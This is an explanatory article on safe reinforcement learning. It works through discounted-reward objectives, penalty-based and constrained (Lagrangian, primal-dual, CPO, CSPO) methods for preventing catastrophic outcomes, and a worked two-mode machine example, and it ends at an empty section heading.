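# Safe reinforcement learning objectives: maximising discounted reward while preventing catastrophic outcomes

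## Reward, discounting and what an average leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that brings in more reward over time. Engineers use the method to train robots, game players, driving systems and language models. The standard objective is to maximise the expected, or average, total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

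An agent can do well on that average and still occasionally do something disastrous. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as learning policies (rules for choosing actions) that maximise expected return in problems where reasonable system performance and/or respect for safety constraints matter during learning and/or deployment. This definition is loose, probably deliberately, because it had to cover two decades of work with little in common. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, use a tighter definition, which is to maximise cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints in training and deployment. Both definitions add safety to the goal of maximising reward, so the standard objective has to be explained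 first.

### The standard objective

The underlying model is the Markov decision process. It has five parts, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out as follows:

- a set of states, such as the position of a vehicle or the condition of a patient;
- a set of actions open to the agent;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
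- a reward function r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

Run a policy once and it produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return of that run is their sum, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

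G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Chance enters through the transitions, so the same policy yields different returns on different runs. The value of a policy from a starting state s is the average over all of them, V(s) = E[G | s₀ = s], and the standard objective is to find the policy with the highest value. (Some authors, García and Fernández among them, use "return" for the average as well as for the sum. For questions of safety it pays to keep the two apart.)

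Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, distinguishes two roles of the discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no fixed end, and it amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step. With steps of a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to an expected remaining time of about two seconds. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), practitioners often discount even in tasks that end by themselves, so keeping the sum finite is not always the reason for discounting.

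If no reward exceeds 1, a policy's value cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call this quantity the effective horizon because it shows roughly how far ahead rewards still matter. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. A reward's weight declines gradually, to about 50% after 69 steps, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000.

### A machine with two modes

A hypothetical machine can work in one of two modes. In fast mode it earns a reward of 1 per step, with a 0.001 chance of catastrophe (a severe, irreversible outcome) at the end of each step. After a catastrophe the reward is 0 forever. In careful mode the machine earns 0.9 per step and never fails. This is a Markov decision process with two states, working and failed. In the working state, the machine has two actions, one for each mode. The failed state is absorbing, which means the machine can never leave it.

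The value of always running fast, with γ = 0.99, follows from looking one step ahead. The machine earns 1 now. With probability 0.999 it is then still working and faces the same prospects as before, one step later; otherwise it gets nothing more. So

V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.999 × V + 0.001 × 0),

which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 1/0.01099 ≈ 90.99. For careful mode the same reasoning gives V = 0.9 + 0.99 × V, so V = 90.

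| | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step while working | 1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of catastrophe per step | 0.001 | 0 |
| Expected return at γ = 0.99 | 90.99 | 90 |
| Chance of catastrophe within 100 steps | 9.5% | 0 |
| Chance of catastrophe within 1,000 steps | 63% | 0 |
| Chance of catastrophe eventually | 100% | 0 |

The fast mode is optimal under the standard objective. Mixing or alternating the modes does not improve on it, because in a problem of this kind some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, and here there are only two such policies.

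The 90.99 is the 100 that a fast machine would earn if it never failed, minus 9.01 for the prospect of catastrophe. Careful mode gives up more than that, 10, to avoid the catastrophe. The formula represents the catastrophe only as a factor of 0.999 multiplying the 0.99. This is mathematically the same as slightly heavier discounting, and its only effect is to shorten the effective horizon from 100 steps to 91. The 9.01 consists entirely of reward the machine would otherwise have earned, so it stays the same even if the catastrophe also injures somebody.

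None of this is a failure of learning. An agent that knew every probability exactly and had unlimited computing power would choose fast, and more training data would only make it choose fast more reliably. The two values differ by about 1%, so a poorly trained agent might well settle on careful by luck. The agent is maximising the stated objective correctly, and anyone who dislikes the result has to change the objective. (The margin is also thin enough that a slightly higher discount factor would reverse the choice.)

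### One run and the average of many

The figure of 90.99 is an average over fast runs with very different returns. About four in five return more than careful mode's 90, some of them close to 100. The rest fail within the first 229 steps and return less than 90. About one fast run in a hundred fails within ten steps, with a return below 10. Careful mode returns 90 every time. In an average, a small gain in most runs can outweigh a large loss in a few. García and Fernández call the standard criterion risk-neutral because it ignores the variance and everything else about the distribution except its mean. They add that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily prevent rare, large negative outcomes.

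Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, using a delivery robot that resembles the two-mode machine. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. Yet a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and from then on it earns nothing.

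Which route is better depends on how long the owner means to keep the robot. On the direct route, the robot lasts about 100 trips on average and collects roughly 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route needs 112 trips to match that, and since each trip takes twice as long, it needs well over twice the time. An owner who wants deliveries for a week may prefer the direct route on purely financial grounds, but an owner who wants them indefinitely should prefer the safe one.

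A reward process is ergodic when the average along one endless run equals the average across many runs at a single moment. An absorbing failure state breaks this equality, and Baumann and colleagues observe that safe reinforcement learning often deals with such "fatal states". The equality can also fail without irreversible failure. In another of their examples, an agent starts with 100 units of wealth and stakes all of it on repeated coin tosses, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But after two tosses the four equally likely outcomes are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so only one in four is ahead, and that share shrinks towards zero with more tosses. Ten simulated agents that followed the policy with the highest expected return all finished near zero.

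That result supports the claim that better optimisation would not solve the problem, because the policy was calculated exactly. It is weaker evidence about discounted objectives, since the coin game and the delivery robot both involve undiscounted totals. The same authors regard the link between discounting and ergodicity in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

### What counts as safe

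So far "safe" has meant that the machine does not fail, but researchers do not agree on that meaning. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) list five definitions and do not choose among them. Two come from general reference works, and the other three, from research on learning agents, lead to different verdicts on what is safe.

The most direct approach is to label states. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) defined safety by the states and transitions that can lead to damage, which the agent must avoid. They added a backup policy that returns the system from a critical state to a safe one. Under this definition, fast mode is unsafe because it is certain to reach the failed state eventually.

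Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, asked instead whether the agent can still return home. They call a policy δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at an unpredictable moment, some return policy brings it home with probability at least δ. They did not require certainty because most physical systems will break under some very unlucky sequence of events. They also showed that safety in this sense is a property of whole policies, so labelling states or actions is not enough. In their counter-example, a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state and take the same action there, but differ in what the agent does over the rest of the run. The risk in the two-mode machine also depends on how long the policy uses fast mode. The machine still works after one fast step with probability 99.9% and after a hundred with probability 90.5%, but with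 unlimited fast steps that probability falls to zero.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that reversibility is the wrong test in many domains because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. This seems right, since a surgical robot should be able to remove a tumour even though the removal is irreversible. But the objection only counts against reversibility as a general definition of safety, and the paper grants that it can be a good rule of thumb in robotics.

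In a third body of work, an agent is safe if it acts, reasons and generalises in line with what people want. This definition is the broadest of the three and can take precedence over the others. Running the two-mode machine fast may be what its owner wants if they know the odds, regard the machine as expendable and have made sure that nobody is near it, but not if they only wrote down the rewards and never thought about failure. The numbers in the Markov decision process are the same in both cases, so this kind of safety depends on facts about people that the process need not contain.

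### Four kinds of criterion

After choosing a meaning, an author has to express it mathematically. García and Fernández sorted the ways of changing the optimisation criterion into four groups.

Under **constrained criteria**, the agent maximises expected return, but only among policies that meet a further condition. The condition may be a limit on the probability of failure or on expected cost, where cost is a number, separate from reward, that records harm at each step. A tight enough limit of either kind rules out fast mode, however high its expected return.

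**Worst-case criteria** rank policies by their worst possible return. The survey gives an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ, while another has 310 + 2γ for both. Choosing the second policy lowers the expected return by 1 point and raises the worst return by 266. For the two-mode machine, the worst run in fast mode fails after one step with a return of 1, while the worst return in careful mode is 90. A variant takes the worst case over transition probabilities that the designer does not know exactly, rather than over chance outcomes.

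**Risk-sensitive criteria** use a parameter to set how much return the agent should give up for less risk. Some pass the return through an exponential function. Others take the expected return and subtract a weighted measure of risk, such as the variance of the return or the probability of ending in an error state. The choice of measure matters because a policy with low variance can still be dangerous.

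The fourth group, **other criteria**, contains measures borrowed mostly from finance, such as value at risk. The 2015 survey placed an early algorithm based on conditional value at risk (the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of runs) in this group, but Kushwaha and colleagues now classify that measure as risk-sensitive. They also report that the constrained approach has become the most common.

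The second half of the 2015 survey covers methods that keep the same criterion but change how the agent explores, for instance by giving it demonstrations or a teacher to consult. These methods can prevent a great deal of damage during training, but they do not change the agent's objective. An agent that explored the two-mode machine without an accident and learned its probabilities correctly would still choose the fast mode.

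## Catastrophe as a penalty in the reward

The simplest way to change the machine's choice is to keep the standard objective and edit the rewards. The designer picks a penalty L and subtracts it from the reward at the step where the catastrophe happens. Any ordinary learning algorithm will still run.

To find how large L must be, write q for the chance of catastrophe per fast step. A fast step now earns 1 − qL on average, so always running fast is worth

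V = (1 − qL) / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − q)).

Careful mode is still worth 90. Setting the two equal and solving for L gives

L = 0.1/q − 89.1.

Fast mode earns 0.1 more per step and lasts 1/q steps on average, so it collects an extra 0.1/q in reward per catastrophe. Failing loses the machine 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 in future reward, even without a penalty. The penalty L has to cover the remaining 0.1/q − 89.1.

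| Chance of catastrophe per fast step | Penalty above which careful mode is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | none needed |
| 0.001 | 10.9 |
| 0.0001 | 910.9 |
| 0.00001 | 9,910.9 |

A rarer catastrophe requires a larger penalty, and no finite penalty works for every q. Suppose the designer believes q is 0.001 and chooses a penalty of 20 to leave a margin. If q is actually 0.0001, fast mode is worth 98.8 and the agent picks it. Making the penalty larger than everything the agent could ever earn isn't enough either. The agent can never earn more than 100, and a penalty of 101 is far short of the 911 needed at this q.

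Whether this is a mistake depends on what L stands for. If a catastrophe really is as bad as losing 20 units of reward, then running fast at a risk of 1 in 10,000 is the right decision. But if the designer is using L to forbid something, the right value of L depends on q, a probability that is hard to measure because the event is rare. For example, 3,000 fast steps without a failure rule out only values of q above 0.001 at the 95% confidence level.

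### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out conditions under which a penalty is certain to succeed. They begin from the observation that some states are not failures yet but lead to failure whatever the agent does, like a car too close to a wall to brake. The remaining states, from which the agent can avoid failure forever, form what they call the viability kernel. They assume that an agent outside the kernel fails within some maximum number of steps, T. They then prove that a finite threshold p* exists. With any penalty above it, every optimal policy avoids failure and also earns the highest return that a safe policy can earn. Their formula for a sufficient threshold is

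p* = [ R × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + d/γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

Here R is the highest reward per step available to an agent that can no longer avoid failure, and V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel for an agent that must stay safe. The small term d compares the best reward for an unsafe action with the worst reward for a safe one. The bracket measures the most an agent could gain by leaving the kernel. Dividing by γ^T compensates for discounting, which multiplies a penalty by γ^T when it arrives T steps after the fatal decision. At γ = 0.99, the division multiplies the penalty by 2.7 if failure takes 100 steps and by about 23,000 if it takes 1,000.

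The formula contains no probability because the theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The two-mode machine doesn't meet this assumption, because a fast step usually does no harm but can cause a catastrophe. A sufficient penalty still exists for each value of the probability q, but it depends on q and can't be calculated from the rewards and the timing alone.

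The result also covers only a requirement of zero risk. Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty is poorly suited to a requirement such as "at most 1% risk". In the two-mode machine, with q back at 0.001, a penalty below 10.9 makes always-fast optimal and a higher penalty makes always-careful optimal. At exactly 10.9, every mixture of the two is worth 90, so the objective does not favour the mixture that meets the limit. The same difficulty affects the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that an algorithm adjusts during training to meet a limit on harm.

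### The smallest penalty, and what happens on either side of it

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest sufficient penalty in problems that do involve chance. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, which may still be above zero. Their "Minmax penalty" is, in size,

(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

or the size of the worst ordinary reward if that is a heavier penalty. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and policies. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. Roughly, the numerator is the most that an agent could gain by being unsafe and C is the least risk it would add by doing so. C thus plays the part that q plays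 in the machine, and as it approaches zero the penalty grows without bound.

The theorem applies when there is no discounting, every run under the policies considered eventually ends, and C is above zero. According to the theorem, any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe. This seems too strong, because in the paper's four-state example a smaller penalty, calculated without D, is sometimes enough. The formula is better read as giving a sufficient penalty rather than the exact minimum.

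In that example, the agent loses 1 point per step, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. When the penalty for the unsafe state is no larger than the penalty for an ordinary step, the optimal policy is to enter the unsafe state immediately, because that ends the run sooner. In the version without randomness, a penalty above 2 makes it optimal to go to the goal instead.

Calculating D and C would require knowing how every policy behaves, so in the practical algorithm the agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses their difference as the penalty. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents this rule as a method that works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune. On the two-mode machine, the rule would give a penalty of a little under 100, which is more than enough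 when q is 0.001 but far too small when q is 0.0001. This does not refute the theorem, because the machine does not meet its assumptions, but it does show that the penalty can be too small when C is left out of the calculation. The 2023 paper justifies leaving C out only for deterministic problems. In other cases it relies on the penalty growing each time the agent enters an unsafe state, so a penalty that is too small is corrected only through the agent's failures.

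In practice, choosing an enormous penalty slows or destabilises learning, even if larger penalties are always sufficient in theory. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They varied the lava penalty from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. Massiani and colleagues warn that an excessive penalty can also discourage exploration and cause numerical problems in the networks that estimate value. In the two-mode machine with q at 0.0001 and L at 911, the agent sees its first penalty after 10,000 fast steps on average, and until then fast mode looks better. That penalty is about 900 times the size of any other reward.

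### Agents that forgot the penalty

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the penalty and acts on it perfectly. In two early experiments with neural networks, agents learned a penalty and later forgot it.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network and learn from a store of past experience. Once such an agent avoids catastrophes, new ones stop entering the store, and the old ones drop out or become a tiny share of it. The network keeps changing to fit the remaining experience and can drift back to the old mistake. A larger negative reward does not help, because the agent now trains on few or none of the examples that carry it.

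They demonstrated this with a toy game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right in small, noisy steps, earns more reward the higher it stands, and dies if it goes over the edge at the top. The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. The network found a good policy quickly, then collapsed into always moving right. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the network settled into a constant rate of failure.

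Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts the chance of catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, and the dangerous ones are stored permanently. A penalty proportional to the predicted danger is then subtracted from the agent's reward. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a model that predicted catastrophe within 5 steps sometimes detected the danger too late to save the pole, so they used 20 steps. Replaying stored catastrophes more often, without a fear model, brought no improvement.

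The results were less consistent on Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The fear model increased reward in both Asteroids and Seaquest, but it reduced deaths in Asteroids and hardly changed the death rate in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent learned to trade lives for points, as a reward-maximising agent should if the penalty is too low. Their main theorem does not rule this out, because it limits how much the fear model can reduce reward but does not limit catastrophes.

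In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) compared penalties with a different method, in which a person blocks dangerous actions until a trained classifier takes over. They also used Atari games and chose the catastrophes themselves. In Pong, for example, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. The comparison agent began under human supervision, then received penalties with nobody blocking its actions. In Pong the penalty was 46 points larger than the highest total return any agent achieved, and in Road Runner it was 15,000 points larger. The agent could always avoid these catastrophes with a last-moment correction, so a penalty of that size should have been enough to prevent them.

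Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalised agents caused far fewer, but their catastrophe rate appeared to settle above zero. Blocking prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, but not in Road Runner.

The agent might have entered the forbidden zone because it chose its actions partly at random, or because it had forgotten the penalty. To separate these explanations, Saunders and colleagues counted how many catastrophes the Pong agent with a blocker attempted per episode, with randomness and learning each switched on or off.

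| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning off, random choice accounted for 3 attempts per 1,000 episodes. When the randomness was removed but learning continued, attempts rose to about one in every 13 episodes. The rate fell to zero only when both learning and randomness were stopped. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the network's probability of taking a catastrophic action still swung between one in a billion and 0.3. This is good evidence for forgetting, although it comes from one game and measures attempts by an agent with a blocker.

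Later work has addressed both causes. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) analysed the common practice of giving the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Such an agent assigns every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, however, the agent's most probable action in every state is safe, and a designer can deploy the agent to take only that action. The penalty has to grow with the bonus, since a large enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty. They also found that the required penalty can be smaller if the agent receives it earlier on the way to failure, which may help explain why Lipton's early warnings worked. Like the 2021 theorem, these results assume deterministic dynamics.

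As for forgetting, *SafeAdapt* (2026) defines a region of the network's parameters within which every policy is safe. An update that stays inside the region cannot bring back a dangerous habit, whatever has dropped out of the agent's memory. This guarantee, too, concerns the most probable action. It also requires somebody to have marked the unsafe actions beforehand, just as a penalty requires a known catastrophe. (For an unknown one a designer can at most assume some large loss.)

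### Whether a reward can express a limit

All this work assumes that safety belongs in a single reward signal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues defend this assumption using Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. They argue that a separate cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and that constrained methods often violate their constraints in practice. On a 2024 poster, they say that a scalar reward is enough to solve tasks safely.

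*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that many objectives cannot be expressed by a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action. When an objective has several parts, one such reward can rank all policies in the same order as the objective only if the objective is a weighted sum of those parts. "Maximise return, provided that expected harm stays below a limit" is not a weighted sum, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. A weighted sum penalises every unit of harm equally, whereas a limit imposes no penalty on harm up to a point and makes anything beyond it unacceptable.

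Suppose, for example, that the owner of the two-mode machine accepts the risk of running it fast in at most one step out of ten. As the share of fast steps increases from zero, the owner's approval should rise until the share reaches 10% and fall afterwards. But whatever rewards we assign to the two modes and the failed state, the policy's value either rises all the way as the share goes from 0% to 100%, falls all the way, or stays constant. It cannot peak at 10%, so no choice of L, and no other reward on the same states, can reproduce the owner's ranking.

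Skalse and Abate prove similar results for two other kinds of objective. The first is risk aversion. When γ is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can reproduce its standard forms, because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned. The second concerns what an agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start", which resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety. For any one environment, some reward expresses this instruction, but no single reward expresses it for all environments. The penalties of 10.9 and 911 have the same weakness, since each is right only for a particular q.

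The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by "express". Nangue Tasse and colleagues need only the best policy to be safe. Skalse and Abate concede that by this standard a reward exists for any fixed policy that does not randomise. A penalty can therefore express "fail as rarely as possible", but generally not "fail with at most this probability". A defender of scalar reward could still reply that the second goal is unreasonable, because a strict limit on risk conflicts with the usual axioms of rational preference. Michael Bowling and others derive rewards from such axioms in work that Skalse and Abate review. The reply will persuade people who already accept the axioms, but it is little help to an engineer who has to meet a legal limit.

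Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly because training rarely finds the best one. Suppose the machine has a third mode, clumsy but perfectly safe, that earns 0.5 per step and is worth 50. With q at 0.001 and a penalty of 20, careful mode ranks first at 90 and fast mode second at 89.2. An agent that has not yet discovered careful mode will therefore prefer fast mode, which is certain to end in catastrophe eventually, to the clumsy mode. A penalty above about 450 would reverse that preference but make learning somewhat slower and less stable. An owner who sets a limit on harm also has to choose a number, and the agent still has to estimate the risk to obey it, but the right number does not change with q or with the rewards for each mode.

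## Limits on expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process records reward and harm separately. It consists of an ordinary Markov decision process, a cost function c(s, a) that gives the harm done at each step, and a limit d. The agent has to find the policy π that maximises the expected return, J_r(π), while keeping the expected discounted cost, J_c(π), within the limit:

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

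A problem can have several cost functions, each with its own limit. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Many of its applications have little to do with dangerous machines. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) mentions routing in telecommunication networks, hospital admissions and infrastructure maintenance.

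Suppose the owner of the two-mode machine accepts at most a 10% chance of failure within the first 1,000 steps. The cost is 1 at the step where the machine fails and 0 at every other step. Since the machine can fail only once, the expected undiscounted sum of costs over 1,000 steps equals the probability of failure. This is 0.632 for fast mode and 0 for careful mode, and the limit d is 0.1.

Suppose also that the machine picks a mode at the start and keeps it. If it picks fast with probability p, its expected cost is 0.632p and its expected return is 90 + 0.992p. The return rises with p, so the best p is the largest that keeps the expected cost within the limit, 0.1/0.632 ≈ 0.158. The expected return is then 90.16 and the probability of failure is exactly 10%.

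The agent takes as much risk as the limit allows because the objective doesn't reward it for taking less. An owner who set 10% as an upper bound but hoped for a much lower failure rate gets a 10% failure rate, for 0.17% more return than in careful mode.

### A price for harm

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian combines both quantities:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

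The Lagrange multiplier λ is zero or positive. The agent picks π to maximise L, and an opponent picks λ to minimise it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If a policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the return. So if the agent moves first, its best choice is the solution to the constrained problem.

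Reversing the order, so that λ is chosen before the policy, makes the problem easier because the agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, which any standard algorithm can solve. (Reward and cost must have the same discount factor, though this makes no difference when there are only two modes to compare.) The reversal does not change the value of the game in finite problems, and *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) proves the same for certain problems with infinitely many states.

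For the machine, fast mode has a Lagrangian of 90.99 − 0.532λ and careful mode one of 90 + 0.1λ. Fast is better when λ is below 1.57 and careful when it is above. The opponent does best at the crossing point, where both are worth 90.16, the same as the return of the best mixture. The 1.57 is the price of harm at the optimum: raising the limit by one percentage point would earn the owner another 0.0157 in return. (It is lower than the 10.9 needed as a penalty in the reward because discounting shrinks that penalty before it arrives, while this price applies to an undiscounted probability.)

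If the Lagrange multiplier is positive at the optimum, the agent's expected harm equals the limit. If the limit were 0.7, the machine could always run fast and the multiplier would be zero.

Even a designer who knew the right value of λ, 1.57, could not simply build it into the reward, because at that value the two modes and all their mixtures score equally, as they did at a penalty of 10.9. A standard algorithm will typically return a deterministic policy, either fast mode, which carries six times the permitted risk, or careful mode, which leaves the allowance unused. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses this error under the name "scalarization fallacy".

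### One cycle of a primal-dual algorithm

Primal-dual algorithms adjust the policy (the primal variable) and the price (the dual variable) in turn. One cycle has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its return and cost.
2. Change the policy to increase the penalised reward r − λc.
3. Replace λ by λ + η(J_c − d), or by zero if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price moves.

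The machine starts with λ = 1 and η = 0.5, and in each cycle it uses whichever mode is better at the current λ. At λ = 1, fast mode is better. Its failure probability exceeds the limit by 0.532, so λ rises by 0.266 to 1.27. Fast mode is still better, and two more cycles raise λ to 1.80. Careful mode is then better. Its failure probability is 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 per cycle. After five cycles, λ reaches 1.55 and the machine returns to fast mode.

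This continues indefinitely, with one fast cycle for every five or six careful ones. The policy never settles, but the long-run share of fast cycles is correct, at 15.8%.

Chen and colleagues use this fact. Earlier methods solved the whole decision problem again for each new penalty weight, whereas theirs makes only one small change to the policy per cycle, shifting probability towards the actions with lower penalised cost. The algorithm outputs a mixture of all the policies it has passed through, and the agent draws one at random before each run and keeps it throughout. Chen and colleagues prove that after T cycles, both the error in the objective and any excess over the limit shrink at least as fast as log(T)/√T. They also note that without averaging, the algorithm never converges on some problems.

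An engineer who deploys the latest policy instead of the mixture gets no such guarantee. In the machine, stopping training in the wrong cycle produces a policy with a 63% chance of failure, even though the average over training is fine. Ding and colleagues criticise the earlier theory for this and offer two algorithms whose latest policy converges. One adds a bonus for varied actions and a small term in λ², which removes ties like the one at 1.57. The other uses the previous gradient to anticipate the next one, which damps the swings. If the limit is tightened slightly, either algorithm can produce a final policy that meets the original limit.

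These proofs assume that some policy keeps expected cost strictly below the limit. No policy can do so when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, so a designer who wants no harm at all gets no guarantee from these proofs.

### Constrained policy optimisation and CSPO

A policy can also break the limit many times before training ends. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the first general-purpose algorithm that trained neural networks under such limits with a guarantee for every update. Instead of adjusting a price gradually, the algorithm solves a small constrained problem at each step. Among policies close to the current one, it looks for the one with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit. The true cost of the new policy is then at most

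d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, from any state, that comes from using the new policy for one action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times ε. This is a worst case, and the method did enforce limits on simulated walking robots, but the bound is too loose to certify a machine.

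The method also needs computationally intensive matrix calculations. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) report in *CSPO* that simpler methods, which adjust a penalty weight λ, often perform as well or better. Their own algorithm, constraint-sensitive policy optimisation, keeps λ and addresses its main weakness, delay. In an ordinary primal-dual method, λ grows only as violations accumulate, so the agent stays unsafe while λ is too low and then becomes too cautious when λ rises too far.

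CSPO adds a second, temporary price. Let g = J_c − d be the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. The agent then faces an effective price of

λ + αwg when g is positive, and λ otherwise.

The weight w is roughly one divided by the squared gradient of g, where the gradient measures how strongly a small change in the policy's parameters affects cost. The more sensitive cost is to these changes, the smaller w is and the weaker the correction, which keeps the update from overshooting. The formula comes from calculating the shortest step back to the limit. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the excess that the algorithm tries to remove in one update.

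If the machine's only parameter is the probability of choosing fast mode, its gradient is 0.632, so w is 2.5. When the machine always runs fast and λ is 1, the ordinary penalty is too low to change anything. Setting α to 0.85, the value that Belouadah and colleagues used for walking robots, raises the effective penalty to 2.13. The probability of fast mode immediately falls, and the extra penalty shrinks with it. If λ stayed at 1, the probability would settle at 0.58, which is still too high, so λ keeps rising until the excess is gone.

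The extra term is zero for any policy within the limit, and Belouadah and colleagues prove that the modified problem has the same solutions as the original, in the sense of the standard first-order conditions for an optimum. CSPO therefore changes how quickly an agent returns to the limit but not what the limit means. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurate estimates of the cost gradient, and that these estimates become noisy when costs are sparse. Rare catastrophes are an extreme case of sparse costs, so the correction may be least reliable for the outcomes that are most important to prevent.

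### Coin tosses and starting states

An agent never needs to randomise when there is no limit on expected harm, but under a limit the best policy may need some randomness to use the allowance exactly. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. With one limit, such a policy chooses at random between two actions in at most one state.

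For a company with 1,000 two-mode machines, the coin toss is harmless. About 158 machines run fast, and about 100 of those, or 10% of the fleet, fail within 1,000 steps. For the owner of a single machine, the 10% limit holds only before the toss. Afterwards the machine is either perfectly safe or has a 63% chance of failing, so an owner who checks then may find the policy far over the limit.

A machine that can count steps can do without the coin by running fast for the first 105 steps, at a total risk just under 10%, and carefully after that. This earns 90.68, more than the mixture's 90.16, because early rewards count for more. But counting steps does not always help, for instance when only the first step matters.

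Ding and colleagues give an example of this kind, which also shows that the best policy can depend on where the agent might have started. There are two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, for no reward or cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, every action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which can offset positive costs. The expected cost must not exceed zero. In the simplest version, γ is 0, so only the first step counts.

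| Chance of starting on the left | Best policy in the left state |
|---|---|
| 50% | always move |
| 75% | stay with probability 2/3 |
| 100% | always stay |

In the middle row, the agent starts on the left and moves in a quarter of runs. It collects a credit in another quarter, so the two cancel out.

Without a limit on expected harm, a single policy can be optimal from every starting state. When the limit applies to the average across starting states, the best policy from one state can depend on how often runs begin in others, because low expected harm from safe states allows more harm from dangerous ones. If the starting states were patients, a clinic could treat frail patients more riskily and still meet its limit by admitting more healthy ones. A separate limit for each starting state would prevent this but could require a very large number of limits.

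### What an average permits

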